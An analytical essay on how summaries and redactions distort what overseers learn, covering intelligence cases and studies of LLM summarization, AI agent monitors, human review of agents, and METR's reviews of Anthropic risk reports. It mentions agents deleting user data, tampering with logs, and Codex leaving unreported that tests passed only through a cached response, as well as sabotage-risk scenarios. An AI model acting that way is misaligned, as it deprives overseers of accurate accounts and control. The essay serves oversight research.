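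Louis Giles, NSA's director of policy, accepted in the agency's *The Gulf of Tonkin Mystery* (2005) that there had been no second attack but denied that NSA had skewed or withheld anything. He said that NSA distributed all of its reports on the intercepts to the CIA, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Defense Intelligence Agency, and that the October chronology was for internal historical use. Johnson knew about the doubt over "comrades", since he mentioned it in his memoirs. Giles suggested that NSA had destroyed the missing Vietnamese text, as it routinely did with other raw intercepts.

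Hanyok replied that the missing items were finished reports and their attachments, which NSA normally kept. He cited an August 1964 memo showing that the chronology began as a joint review with the Defense Intelligence Agency. Johnson had noticed the problem and asked about it, but the experts wrongly told him that "two comrades" could mean either two boats or two men. Hanyok considered the first reading impossible in Vietnamese, and somebody could have checked the original text.

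Giles has a point about the word "withheld". If the individual reports reached other agencies, officials could in principle have pieced together the truth. Hanyok also thought San Miguel's version was probably circulating in Washington. But people with a few hours to decide on air strikes will rely on the summary and the translation in front of them. Hanyok has strong evidence that the summaries were one-sided, but a less certain case that NSA intended to mislead anyone.

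The historian Edwin Moise came close to finding the merged translation years earlier. He obtained heavily redacted copies of NSA's translation and the San Miguel reports and noticed that they shared phrases about planes being shot down. But he couldn't easily tell from the redacted copies that San Miguel's reports had come first.

### The key judgments on Iran, 2007

In December 2007, Mike McConnell, then Director of National Intelligence, released the key judgments of a new estimate on Iran. They began with a high-confidence statement that "in fall 2003, Tehran halted its nuclear weapons program". A footnote defined the program as work on designing and building a weapon, along with secret work on converting and enriching uranium. The definition excluded the enrichment that Iran declared and described as civilian.

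That exclusion mattered a great deal. In February 2008, McConnell told senators that an effective nuclear weapon requires fissile material, a means of delivery and a working warhead. According to the transcript in Iran Watch's *Senate Select Committee on Intelligence Hearing* (2008), he said Iran had stopped designing warheads and had ended a covert military effort to produce fissile material, but was still enriching uranium at its declared sites and developing ballistic missiles. He called producing fissile material the hardest part of the process. The agencies thought Iran might technically have enough for a weapon by late 2009, though they judged this unlikely.

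Many readers took the opening sentence to mean that the danger had passed. The Washington Times (2008) noted that most news coverage had focused on that sentence. Horovitz wrote in the newspaper column *Editor's Notes* that the estimate had "essentially cleared Iran" of pursuing a bomb. The definition was hard to get across even when McConnell tried to correct the impression. The New York Sun's *U.S. Spy Chief Retreats on Iran Estimate* began by saying the December finding was that Iran had halted its "nuclear program", without the word "weapons". That description was false because Iran was still enriching uranium.

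At the hearing, McConnell said he would have explained that Iran had halted only one portion of the program, "maybe the least significant". According to a news report quoted on the blog Wolf Howling (2008), he acknowledged that leaving the definition to a footnote was misleading, but the remarks quoted in the report don't mention the footnote. Attorney General Barr later put a narrow definition of "coordinated" in a footnote to his letter on the Mueller report.

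In Iran Watch's *Media Roundtable with National Intelligence Director Mike McConnell*, McConnell explained how this happened. The analysts had not written the key judgments for the public. But the new finding contradicted what officials, including McConnell, had been saying in public, and the administration decided it had to release the finding. "Now I'm trapped," he recalled thinking, because if he changed the wording, people would accuse him of manipulating the intelligence.

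His solution put the same words before a different audience. Officials who read the classified estimate could be expected to know that a weapons program has several parts and that enrichment was continuing, but newspaper readers often didn't. The release would easily have met Directive 209's later requirement that a tearline be consistent with the original, since it used the original sentences. McConnell could have left the judgments unchanged and added a separate introduction, clearly marked as new, that explained the three components. He told reporters that he would have done so if he had known from the start that the text would become public.

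McConnell wasn't a neutral judge of the text, since he had to reconcile it with his own earlier statements. Senator Christopher Bond, the intelligence committee's vice chairman, also objected to how the agencies had written the public version, which he thought should have led with the confirmation that Iran had once had a weapons program. That is partly a political preference about what to emphasize. *The Devaluation of the National Intelligence Estimate of the Iranian Threat*, from the Israeli institute INSS, notes that McConnell's testimony later that month emphasized enrichment and missiles more than the December text had. The objection about the definition is stronger because a reader who missed the footnote would be wrong about what Iran had stopped doing, whatever policy toward Iran they favored.

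### Intent, and checks that could have worked

| Case | How the summary misled | Evidence of intent | Check that could have caught it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 2002 | Lost confidence language, missing contrary views, a scope that excluded when Iraq would use its weapons, and no sign of what was gone | Unproven. The drafters' explanations cover some changes but not the added threat. | Approval of the final text by the dissenting agencies, after comparing it with the whole estimate |
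| Gulf of Tonkin, 1964 | Missing contrary evidence, lost doubts about the translation, and no sign of what was gone | Hanyok thought the selection was probably deliberate. NSA's policy director disagreed. | A reviewer with access to every relevant intercept and to the Vietnamese text |
| Iran, 2007 | A term with a narrower meaning than readers assumed | None. McConnell kept the wording to avoid a charge of manipulation. | A trial reading by someone who hadn't seen the estimate |

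Two of the worst changes put new words into the summaries. Someone added the phrase about the US homeland to the Iraq white paper, and NSA changed "comrades" to "ships". A reviewer who looked only at deleted passages would have missed both. The Iraq editors would have needed to check every sentence of the white paper against the estimate, including the sentences that looked complete.

The Energy Department and Air Force intelligence were well placed to do this for the tubes and the drone, because each would have looked for its own dissent. They had clearances and had already helped write the estimate, so asking them would have taken little time and exposed no secrets. The senators who protested had also read both versions, but they saw the problem only after the white paper was public, and they couldn't describe the missing parts until Tenet declassified them.

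A reviewer of the Tonkin summaries would have had to start from the full set of intercepts and look for evidence against an attack. Checking each summary against the reports it used wouldn't have been enough, because a one-sided selection can consist entirely of accurate quotations. On August 6, a Defense Intelligence Agency representative asked NSA for more, reporting that McNamara had found the third summary insufficient for his purposes. NSA then discovered that it had no intercepts from just before the supposed attack and urgently asked its listening posts for more, but they had nothing to add. The people who had ordered the air strikes needed to know about this gap in the evidence, which was by then two days old, but NSA never addressed it in its later summaries.

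A line-by-line comparison would have found nothing wrong with the Iran release. McConnell's staff could have shown the first page to a few people who knew nothing about the estimate and asked them what Iran had stopped doing and what it was still doing. If most had answered that Iran had given up trying to get a bomb, McConnell would have known before publication that the definition needed to move out of the footnote.

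## Experiments on what summaries lose and readers miss

Experiments can show how often summaries distort a record, which the Iraq, Tonkin and Iran cases cannot, because researchers choose the texts before they know how the summaries will turn out. Most recent experiments test language models, which already do much of the reading and condensing of agent transcripts (METR's investigators relied on them at OpenAI). But the texts are mostly scientific and medical, and nothing in them has to be kept secret, so the experiments measure the effects of condensing or rewording without redaction.

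### How models broaden a finding

*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) examines 4,900 summaries that ten models wrote of 200 abstracts from leading science and medical journals and 100 full medical articles. It looks for three changes that broaden a conclusion: dropping the words that limit a claim to certain people or quantities, changing past tense to present, and turning a description into a recommendation.

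One abstract reported that a weekly dose of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. The summary generated by LLaMA 3.3 70B left out the dose, the placebo and the 26 weeks, and described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients.

Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 stated a broad conclusion of one of these kinds. When the researchers simply asked for a summary, the number rose to 89 for LLaMA 3.3 and 65 for ChatGPT-4o. The number was 19 for Claude 2, and 31 and 40 for two later Claude models, but Peters and Chin-Yee found no statistically significant difference between any Claude model's summaries and the original abstracts.

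Telling a model not to introduce inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion (the chance that a summary contains one, divided by the chance that it doesn't). ChatGPT-4o went from 65 broad conclusions to 80, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved from 31 to 24. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracy may have made it more likely, much as people told not to think of a pink elephant think of one, but they didn't test this.

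Experts had already summarized the 100 full articles for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. Their summaries were not significantly more likely than the articles to contain broad conclusions. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. This comparison covered only GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek, which are now old, and the experts were specialists writing for other specialists. A company's press office might do no better than the models. Broad conclusions aren't always wrong, and Peters and Chin-Yee didn't judge whether the evidence supported them.

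*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) compared summaries by five frontier models with human summaries and found that the human ones were still better in general quality. The gap grew when the researchers used newly written human summaries that the models were unlikely to have seen in training.

Part of the problem may be how models interpret what they read. *Generics in science communication* (2026) found that laypeople, scientists and two leading models interpret unquantified claims differently, and that the models may take them more broadly than their writers intended. An investigator who writes "agents tamper with logs" may mean a few agents in one test, but a model could read this as a claim about agents in general and put that broader claim in its summary.

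### How rewording changes certainty

The closest test on 2026 models measured certainty instead of scope. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had models reword 397 scientific findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports. Another model, GPT-5.4-mini, then judged which version sounded more certain, without being told which was the original. To check its judgments, the researchers had 129 people compare 240 of the pairs. GPT-5.4-mini matched the average human opinion better than a typical individual did, though the people agreed only weakly with one another.

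When asked only to paraphrase a scientific finding, the five models in the main test changed its certainty in 37.5% to 64% of cases. When asked to rewrite it for a newspaper, two of them changed it about 75% of the time. Certainty changed less often in radiology sentences, in 12.5% to 38% of cases. Most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise certainty as to lower it. In published news versions of the same findings, human writers changed the certainty 24% of the time, but they may have had context that the models lacked.

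Larger models helped only somewhat. Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty in 56% of newspaper rewrites, compared with 75% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, but the two were almost equal on radiology sentences. GPT-5.4 changed the certainty in 46% of newspaper rewrites, and lowered it about twice as often as it raised it. Readers therefore can't correct a model's summary simply by assuming it is overconfident.

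In a further test on whole abstracts, the models changed the certainty of 15% to 25% of the claims that the judge could match to the original. They raised certainty at least three times as often as they lowered it. Belem and colleagues call this result initial evidence because they hadn't validated the judge against human judgments for this longer task.

Claude Haiku 4.5 raised the certainty of 20% of radiology sentences when it paraphrased them once, and of 40% after paraphrasing its own output five times. On scientific findings, though, most of the change came in the first rewrite. Repeated rewriting matters for agents because a finding may pass from a sub-agent to a main agent, then into a report, and then into a summary of the report.

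Explicit instructions to preserve meaning and certainty, and to add nothing, reduced the share of paraphrases that changed the level of certainty from 51% to 40%, and the share of newspaper rewrites that did so from 64% to 42%. About two in five rewrites still had the wrong level of certainty, but with these instructions the increases and decreases roughly balanced, so an average would hide the errors.

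The two studies found different effects of temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. At zero, the least random setting, Peters and Chin-Yee found far fewer broad conclusions, while Belem and colleagues found more changes in certainty. Both results could be right because the studies measured different things, but an editor can't rely on temperature to preserve caveats.

Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, tested dropped qualifiers more directly, using medical notes. They gave three models 1,200 clinical documents and asked for summaries that one clinician could hand to another. The summaries left out about half of the conditions the researchers had labeled in the originals. When summaries mentioned a condition, they kept the original level of certainty 43% to 46% of the time. In another 38% to 42% of cases, they dropped the qualifier entirely, as when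 "possible pneumonia" becomes "pneumonia". Telling the models to preserve uncertain statements raised the share they got right to between 56% and 63%.

These figures are rough. A rule-based program found the qualifiers, and reviewers judged 82% of the 891 results they checked to be correct. More than a third of the labeled phrases were firm negatives such as "no evidence of", so the rates cover more than hedges.

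Du and colleagues also asked one of the models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to judge how certain short passages were. It chose the right level 78% of the time, so it could often recognize the kinds of qualifiers it dropped when summarizing. Summaries scored around 82% on a common automated measure of text similarity, whether or not the researchers had told the models to keep uncertain statements. A company that checked its summaries with that measure would probably miss the dropped qualifiers.

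Summaries may lose informal hedges most easily. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) found that summaries of Japanese YouTube videos lost conversational hedges and gained a smaller number of formal ones. Chains of thought often contain informal hedges too, such as "hmm, maybe", so a summary could make an agent seem more certain about its actions than it was.

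### Summaries of reasoning and actions

Anthropic and OpenAI give customers who use their models through an API (a programming interface) a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the chain of thought. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) found that summaries for Claude models were about a fifth as long as the hidden reasoning. The difference in length doesn't show how much a reader would miss, because a model may repeat itself a lot when working on a hard problem. A better test would be to ask readers of each version what the model knew and what it was trying to do, then compare their answers.

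A summary is sometimes more useful than the raw log. *Hodoscope* (2026) describes software that summarizes each action an agent takes, groups similar actions and ranks them for inspection. On one set of agent runs, the first confirmed problem ranked third when the software used summaries and 31st when it used raw text. The differences were smaller on two other sets (first instead of third, and third instead of eighth). Raw logs contain so much task- or tool-specific vocabulary that two actions with the same purpose can look unrelated.

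A summary can be quite crude if it only has to send a reviewer to the right part of the log, where the reviewer can read what happened. Replacing the summarizing model and another component with weaker ones from 2024 made little difference. Someone outside the company who gets a sanitized summary can't read the log.

### Whether monitors find the important choices

A person or a model has to notice a consequential choice before anyone can summarize it. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether eight models could notice such choices. Its benchmark, AgentMonBench, has three parts with 100 examples each, all from software engineering.

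In the first part, the researchers deleted several requirements from a task's instructions and asked the monitor (the model doing the checking) to find choices in the code that the instructions no longer covered. In the second, they changed each program's behavior in five ways that its existing tests did not catch. One change replaced a scoring rule that required an exact answer with one that accepted similar answers, so scores from before and after the change were not comparable.

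The third part is the closest to real oversight. It uses 100 sessions in which a person worked with a coding agent and later objected to something the agent had done, such as deleting saved data during a cleanup. The monitor receives only the part of the session before the objection. It must identify the choice the user would want to check and point to the evidence.

Given the original log, the monitors cited at least one of the right pieces of evidence in 34% to 55% of sessions. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 48%, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 did best. This measure is fairly generous because a single correct citation was enough, but it is also harsh because each session had only one target. A monitor got no credit for flagging a different choice that the user hadn't complained about but perhaps should have.

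Monitors did worse on longer logs. For three of the models, the average fell from 67% on the shortest third of sessions to 42% on the longest third. The sessions averaged about 54,000 tokens, while the machine-learning run that Pilditch and colleagues examined was about 240 times as long. The trend can't be reliably extrapolated that far, but a monitor that misses half of the important evidence in a short session is unlikely to be thorough with a much longer one.

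Sun and colleagues also tried organizing the log before the monitor read it. Their software grouped each request with the agent's actions and its response, without using a model to paraphrase them, and linked every item to its place in the original. All eight monitors then found the right evidence more often, in 37% to 61% of sessions. On the longest sessions, the average for the three models rose by about 11 percentage points. But one GPT-5.6 model described the questionable choice slightly less well, even though it cited the right evidence more often.

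The researchers then gave OpenAI's coding agent Codex a version of this software and had it review its own work on five research tasks based on real problems. In one, the checks on a connection to an outside service had passed only because they reused a saved response instead of contacting the service. Codex told the user this only when it had the software. Five tasks are too few to establish how well this would work in general.

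### What people miss when they can see everything

People who check agents' work have similar trouble, even when nothing is redacted. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of an agent that browses the web. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company, and eight people took part in both of the first two.

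The first study used the agent's ordinary display, which lists its steps with short summaries and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts produced a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent hadn't found the youth price and had estimated it instead. Only three of those six participants noticed.

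In the second study, participants judged finished answers using one of three new displays. They recognized wrong answers as wrong 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text that cited screenshots, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the assumptions the agent had made. The tasks differed between displays, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable, but participants' written comments help explain the order. Several accepted wrong answers because the agent's process seemed reasonable, and a flowchart makes the process look tidy while hiding the step that went wrong.

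In the third study, the researchers compared the ordinary display with one that combined the list of requirements and assumptions with links to the full log. Each participant judged four answers with each display, and two of the four were wrong.

| Measure | Ordinary display | New display | Difference in standard deviations (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 73% | 77% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
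| Time taken to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence in all judgments, from 1 to 7 | 4.17 | 4.60 | 0.56 (−1.19 to 2.51) |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

The improvement in accuracy amounts to two more correct judgments out of 48. The time saved is larger, but its interval includes zero, so it could be due to chance. The best-supported effect is that the clearer display made participants more confident in wrong answers they had accepted. This is the only effect in the table whose interval excludes zero, and it barely does. With so few participants, none of these results is firm.

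The design of the display may have contributed. The researchers wrote its contents by hand but followed the agent's own account, so participants saw a green check mark even when the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement. A company that turns an agent's report into a neat summary could easily repeat the agent's errors in the same way. However, participants liked seeing the agent's assumptions and what it had failed to find, and a sanitized summary can often include both without revealing anything sensitive.

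*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger study with 36 participants. Each used a coding agent for six short Python tasks. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had an obvious fault that made an automatic check fail, and in two it had a silent defect that the check missed. Participants were told in the instructions that the check covered only basic functions. They could read the code, run it, change it and question the agent.

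Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with available results. After 79% of the misses, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was almost the same whether or not they had fixed the defect. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were somewhat more informative, averaging 4.1 for the defects they caught and 3.5 for those they missed. Time spent was a better indicator, at 10.8 minutes for tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes for the others.

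The researchers traced where the checking failed:

| What the participant did | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the required automatic check | 65 |
| Checked a risk related to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognized the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects by other means. The largest loss came between the first two rows, when people reran the supplied example or asked the agent to "check" its code. In a billing task, for instance, the agent's code ignored refunds. The supplied example didn't reveal this, but a test with a charge and an equal refund would have, because the balance should have been zero. Most people did some checking, so readers learn little from an overseer's statement that "we reviewed the agent's work" unless it includes what the reviewers looked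 for.

An obvious failure seemed to make people more careful for a short time. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from just six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat it as suggestive. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects and beginners 17%. The study is also limited because the programs were short, the researchers had planted the defects, and some defects were much harder than others, with success rates from 8% to 75%.

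Experienced developers take similar shortcuts at work. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who used coding agents at least weekly, 12 of them at the researchers' own company. Some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the agents' code was correct, because the code was hard to review.

### How readers respond to silence

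The evidence in these studies was available to anyone who looked, but readers of a redacted report must also draw the right conclusion from what is missing. The economists Jin, Luca and Martin tested this with a simple game in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021). One player saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could either reveal it truthfully or stay silent. The other player then guessed the number. The guesser earned more for a closer guess, and the first player earned more for a higher one.

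If guessers were skeptical enough, players would hide only the lowest number. In the experiment, players with high numbers revealed them and players with low numbers often didn't. Many guessers weren't suspicious enough of silence, so players benefited from hiding low numbers. The players who hid their numbers had accurate beliefs, on average, about how guessers would respond.

The guessers' mistake persisted when they didn't get repeated feedback about the hidden numbers. Readers of redacted reports seldom get such feedback about what was removed. If the cuts are unmarked, readers are worse off than the guessers, who at least knew that a number was hidden.

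Feedback may help people check agents too. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their results after the first three tasks, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51% in the second round. Practice could explain some of the improvement, and participants' confidence didn't become noticeably more accurate.

### The comparison these experiments leave out

None of these experiments compared the decisions of overseers who saw a redacted transcript with those of overseers who saw the full one. The summarization studies measured changes in wording but didn't test whether readers would act differently. The studies of overseers measured judgments, but every participant could inspect the agent's full log or code. It is therefore reasonable to infer from the two sets of results that a lost qualifier leads an overseer to the wrong decision, but nobody in these studies observed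 this happening.

A direct test would need three groups of readers, all making the same decision about the same agent runs. The first would get the full transcript, the second an ordinary summary with nothing redacted, and the third a sanitized summary of the same length. Any difference between the first and second groups would come from condensing, and any difference between the second and third would come from removing sensitive details. If researchers compared only the full transcript with the sanitized summary, they could easily mistake the effects of condensing for the effects of redaction.

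They would also need runs with a known right answer. Dissanayake's participants could see the entire program and still missed most of the silent defects, so agreement between readers of the full and sanitized versions might only mean that both groups had overlooked the same thing. Planting the misconduct, as Sun and colleagues planted changes in code, would solve this but make the runs less realistic.

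Such a study would have to be much larger than the existing ones. Suppose 50% of people who read the full transcript would halt the agent, compared with 60% of those who read the sanitized summary. If each person judged one run, researchers would need nearly 400 readers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. They would need fewer people if each judged several runs, but the total number of transcripts to read would still be large.

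## AI company risk reports and the outsiders who read them unredacted

Staff at METR have read the unredacted versions of several AI company risk reports and told the public whether the redacted parts mattered. METR (short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is based in Berkeley, California. It says donations fund its work, though AI companies also give it access to their models and free tokens to run them.

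Most of the reports come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In a risk report, the company argues that its current models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe and presents its evidence. It writes an internal version and publishes an edited one.

### The first review, October 2025

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covers Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic had argued that neither model was likely to contribute to a catastrophe by acting on its own, for example by hiding back doors in code or skewing a government's decisions. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report and the edited version it planned to publish. METR also received a draft critique by an internal Anthropic team, sample data from earlier tests, and the evidence Anthropic had used to decide that Opus 4 fell below one of its safety thresholds.

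METR then sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions the argument seemed to depend on and asked the company to confirm them. It also asked how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitors, and whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report. METR published the checklist but could not publish Anthropic's answers.

At Anthropic's request, METR also commented publicly on the redactions. It considered four things:

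- what kind of information Anthropic had removed, and how much
- whether the company's published reasons for removing it were sound
- whether the cuts struck a reasonable balance between Anthropic's interests and the public's
- whether any cut was material to METR's disagreements with the report

METR found the redactions relatively small. They covered how Anthropic trains its models and filters their training data, how the models differ across generations, and the status of internal research. Anthropic marked each redaction where it occurred, and METR confirmed this, so readers knew that nothing was missing elsewhere. METR also accepted Anthropic's two reasons for the redactions, preventing misuse and protecting commercially sensitive information.

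One group of cuts did matter. Anthropic had removed its reasons for ruling out dramatic differences in capability between Opus 4 and an earlier model, and between Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. METR recommended summarizing the missing material. The final version disclosed some details about Opus 4.1 and the fact that Anthropic had given METR an estimate of how much more "effective compute" (a measure that combines computing power with improvements in method) had gone into Opus 4, but not the estimate itself. Readers therefore learned what kind of evidence there was and that an outsider had seen it, which is about as much as a good tearline would have given them.

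METR tried to indicate wherever nonpublic evidence had informed its conclusions. It agreed "based on the evidence and reasoning presented in the report" that the risk from Anthropic's internal use of Opus 4 was very low. For Opus 4.1, it said it agreed on the basis of redacted information. A skeptical reader could check the first conclusion but had to take the second on trust. Any review that draws on private evidence should make this distinction, since doing so takes only a few words and reveals no secrets.

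METR also rated separately whether a claim came with enough information, whether the reasoning was rigorous, and whether METR agreed with it. An earlier draft of the review raised 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the final version raised 3 and 9. The numbers fell partly because Anthropic fixed problems before publication, so the review benefited the public, including people who never read it.

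The fourth question was rather narrow, because a redaction can also matter to a claim that the reviewer agrees with, as the one about Opus 4.1 did. METR mentioned that redaction anyway, but a reviewer who followed the question's wording strictly might not have.

### When the published evidence was too weak

In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, using a copy that contained five passages missing from the public version. METR (2026) was harsher in its next review, published in May, of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. The report had argued that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR accepted this conclusion but found that the report didn't support it.

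Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey about the model. METR thought the survey proved little, partly because the sample was too small and the answer options were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one, a minor mistake that matters more in a small survey. METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only the report. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests.

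A member of the public who reasoned as carefully as METR but had only the report would therefore have reached the opposite conclusion, mostly because of faults in the report's argument. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the section had no marked redactions, though it relied on some nonpublic evidence. METR did not review Anthropic's decision to leave that evidence out. A report with no marked redactions can still omit a great deal, and a reviewer who judges only the redactions will not assess those omissions.

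### How the redaction summary statement developed

METR had already tried telling readers what had been redacted. In a 2025 forum comment on METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, Lucas Sato listed the redactions: details of the assurance checklist, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report to OpenAI. None of the redactions had affected the conclusions.

By May 2026, METR was putting a formal redaction summary statement at the top of its Frontier Risk Report on agents inside four AI companies. METR wrote that, except where the text noted otherwise, there was "no additional redacted information that was important to our conclusions". METR had first prepared a private report for each company, and the companies approved which nonpublic facts it could disclose. METR then wrote the public report, which the companies had no right to approve. This was an improvement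 on some earlier arrangements. The companies received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response.

METR acknowledged that any company could silently withdraw from the process, for any reason, before it approved the use of its information. Readers know that four companies stayed, but they can't tell whether any others started and then left. A company with alarming results would have had the most reason to leave, so the report may give too favorable a picture of the industry.

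METR also needed to stay on good terms with the companies and acknowledged that this affected its decisions. It had "a relatively high bar" for contesting redactions. It sometimes dropped an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. One reader commented under the summary that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

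METR stood by its conclusions, and the omissions it described may all have been minor. But the redaction summary statement covers only information that a company removed. It leaves out claims that METR decided not to make, which are harder to detect because no company had to ask for their removal.

In October 2026, METR published principles for working with AI companies. According to its November reports, these principles let METR disclose whether a company has redacted anything and whether any finding depends significantly on the redacted material. Other reports were still being written under older agreements with different terms. On October 20, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have redacted any part of their review or vetoed it altogether. Anthropic did neither, and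 they changed none of their conclusions while the company was reviewing their text.

METR published two more documents about Anthropic on November 5. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) assessed part of the company's August report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) investigated how much AI was speeding up the company's own work. The statements at the top of METR's 2026 reports make quite different promises:

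| Report | What the companies could do | What the statement tells readers |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, May | Redact their own nonpublic information or withdraw silently | Nothing else important to the conclusions is missing, except where noted |
| Review of the misalignment section, October 20 | Redact or veto the review | Anthropic redacted nothing |
| Review of the automated R&D section, November 5 | Redact nonpublic information | The text describes every redaction that was important to the conclusions |
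| Assessment of AI R&D acceleration, November 5 | Redact nonpublic information | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |

The third and fourth statements are more useful than a bare assurance that nothing important is missing, because readers can learn from them which conclusions to treat with caution. But readers have to look closely at the wording, because someone who has seen several of these notices could easily mistake the fourth for another routine disclaimer.

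### The "factor of 2" in Anthropic's August report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes a section on the scope of its redactions. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, was pleasantly surprised by how much alarming information the company had volunteered. He found the report moderately reassuring "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it".

The report addressed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) summarized the public answer on August 14. AI was making research significantly faster, and Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code Anthropic added to its products, but the company did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI.

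METR read the private version. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, sets out the difference between the two:

| Public version | Private version |
|---|---|
| Research is significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" | The central estimate is just below 2 |
| | That estimate is more likely too high than too low |
| | "It seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall" |

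METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". This is a fairly mild criticism, and Brinsa doesn't report any accusation that Anthropic had misled the public.

The public wording is defensible, since Anthropic's best estimate was below 2 and the company thought the true figure was probably lower still. The company also acknowledged growing uncertainty about the risks from autonomous AI systems. But "not yet by a factor of 2" could describe a speedup of 1.2 as well as one of 1.97, and it doesn't reveal that the company considered a figure above 2 plausible. As in the Iraq white paper, the public version kept the judgment but omitted the doubt about it, though here the omission made the situation look less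 alarming.

The doubt matters because 2 is also the number in Anthropic's safety policy. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that, under the version in force since July, Anthropic crosses a threshold if it observes or expects its models' capabilities to improve at twice their fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. The increase must also plausibly result from AI automating the work. The risk report uses a slightly different measure, which compares research with and without AI help, but a reader who wants to know whether Anthropic is near the threshold will naturally look at the report's figure.

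METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but it thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Suppose a regulator had planned to start asking questions once a crossing became plausible. The public sentence would not have been decision-preserving for that regulator, who would have waited after reading it but called Anthropic that week after reading the private version.

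Trade secrecy doesn't explain the difference very well. A competitor might learn something about how Anthropic trains its models from the figures behind the 1.97. But it would have learned almost nothing from "roughly two", because Anthropic had already announced that its research was significantly faster and that the factor was below 2.

Nobody could have found this by studying the redactions in the public report, because the sentence looks complete. Finding it required reading both versions, and METR's review came out almost twelve weeks after the news coverage of the report. By then, Anthropic had released new models and filed to go public.

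### An assessment without most of its best evidence

For the November assessment, METR had much more access than a private copy of a report would give. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes a team equal to about two and a half full-time staff that worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. The team held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR accepted free tokens but no payment. According to Brinsa, Anthropic could decline individual requests, but METR still got more access than it expected. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models and did not get to.

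Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covered only well-specified tasks, which have clear goals and results that someone can grade. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase.

According to the redaction summary at the top, METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for those conclusions. METR included a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Together, the table and notes in the text describe every redaction that was important to METR's conclusions, although METR found some of them hard to describe clearly without revealing what had been redacted.

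Readers can use a table like this to see whether the missing text was a minor figure or the main reason for a conclusion, which a black bar would hide. METR describes the missing evidence and connects it with the findings, so readers can see which findings they can check. They still can't judge whether METR interpreted the evidence correctly.

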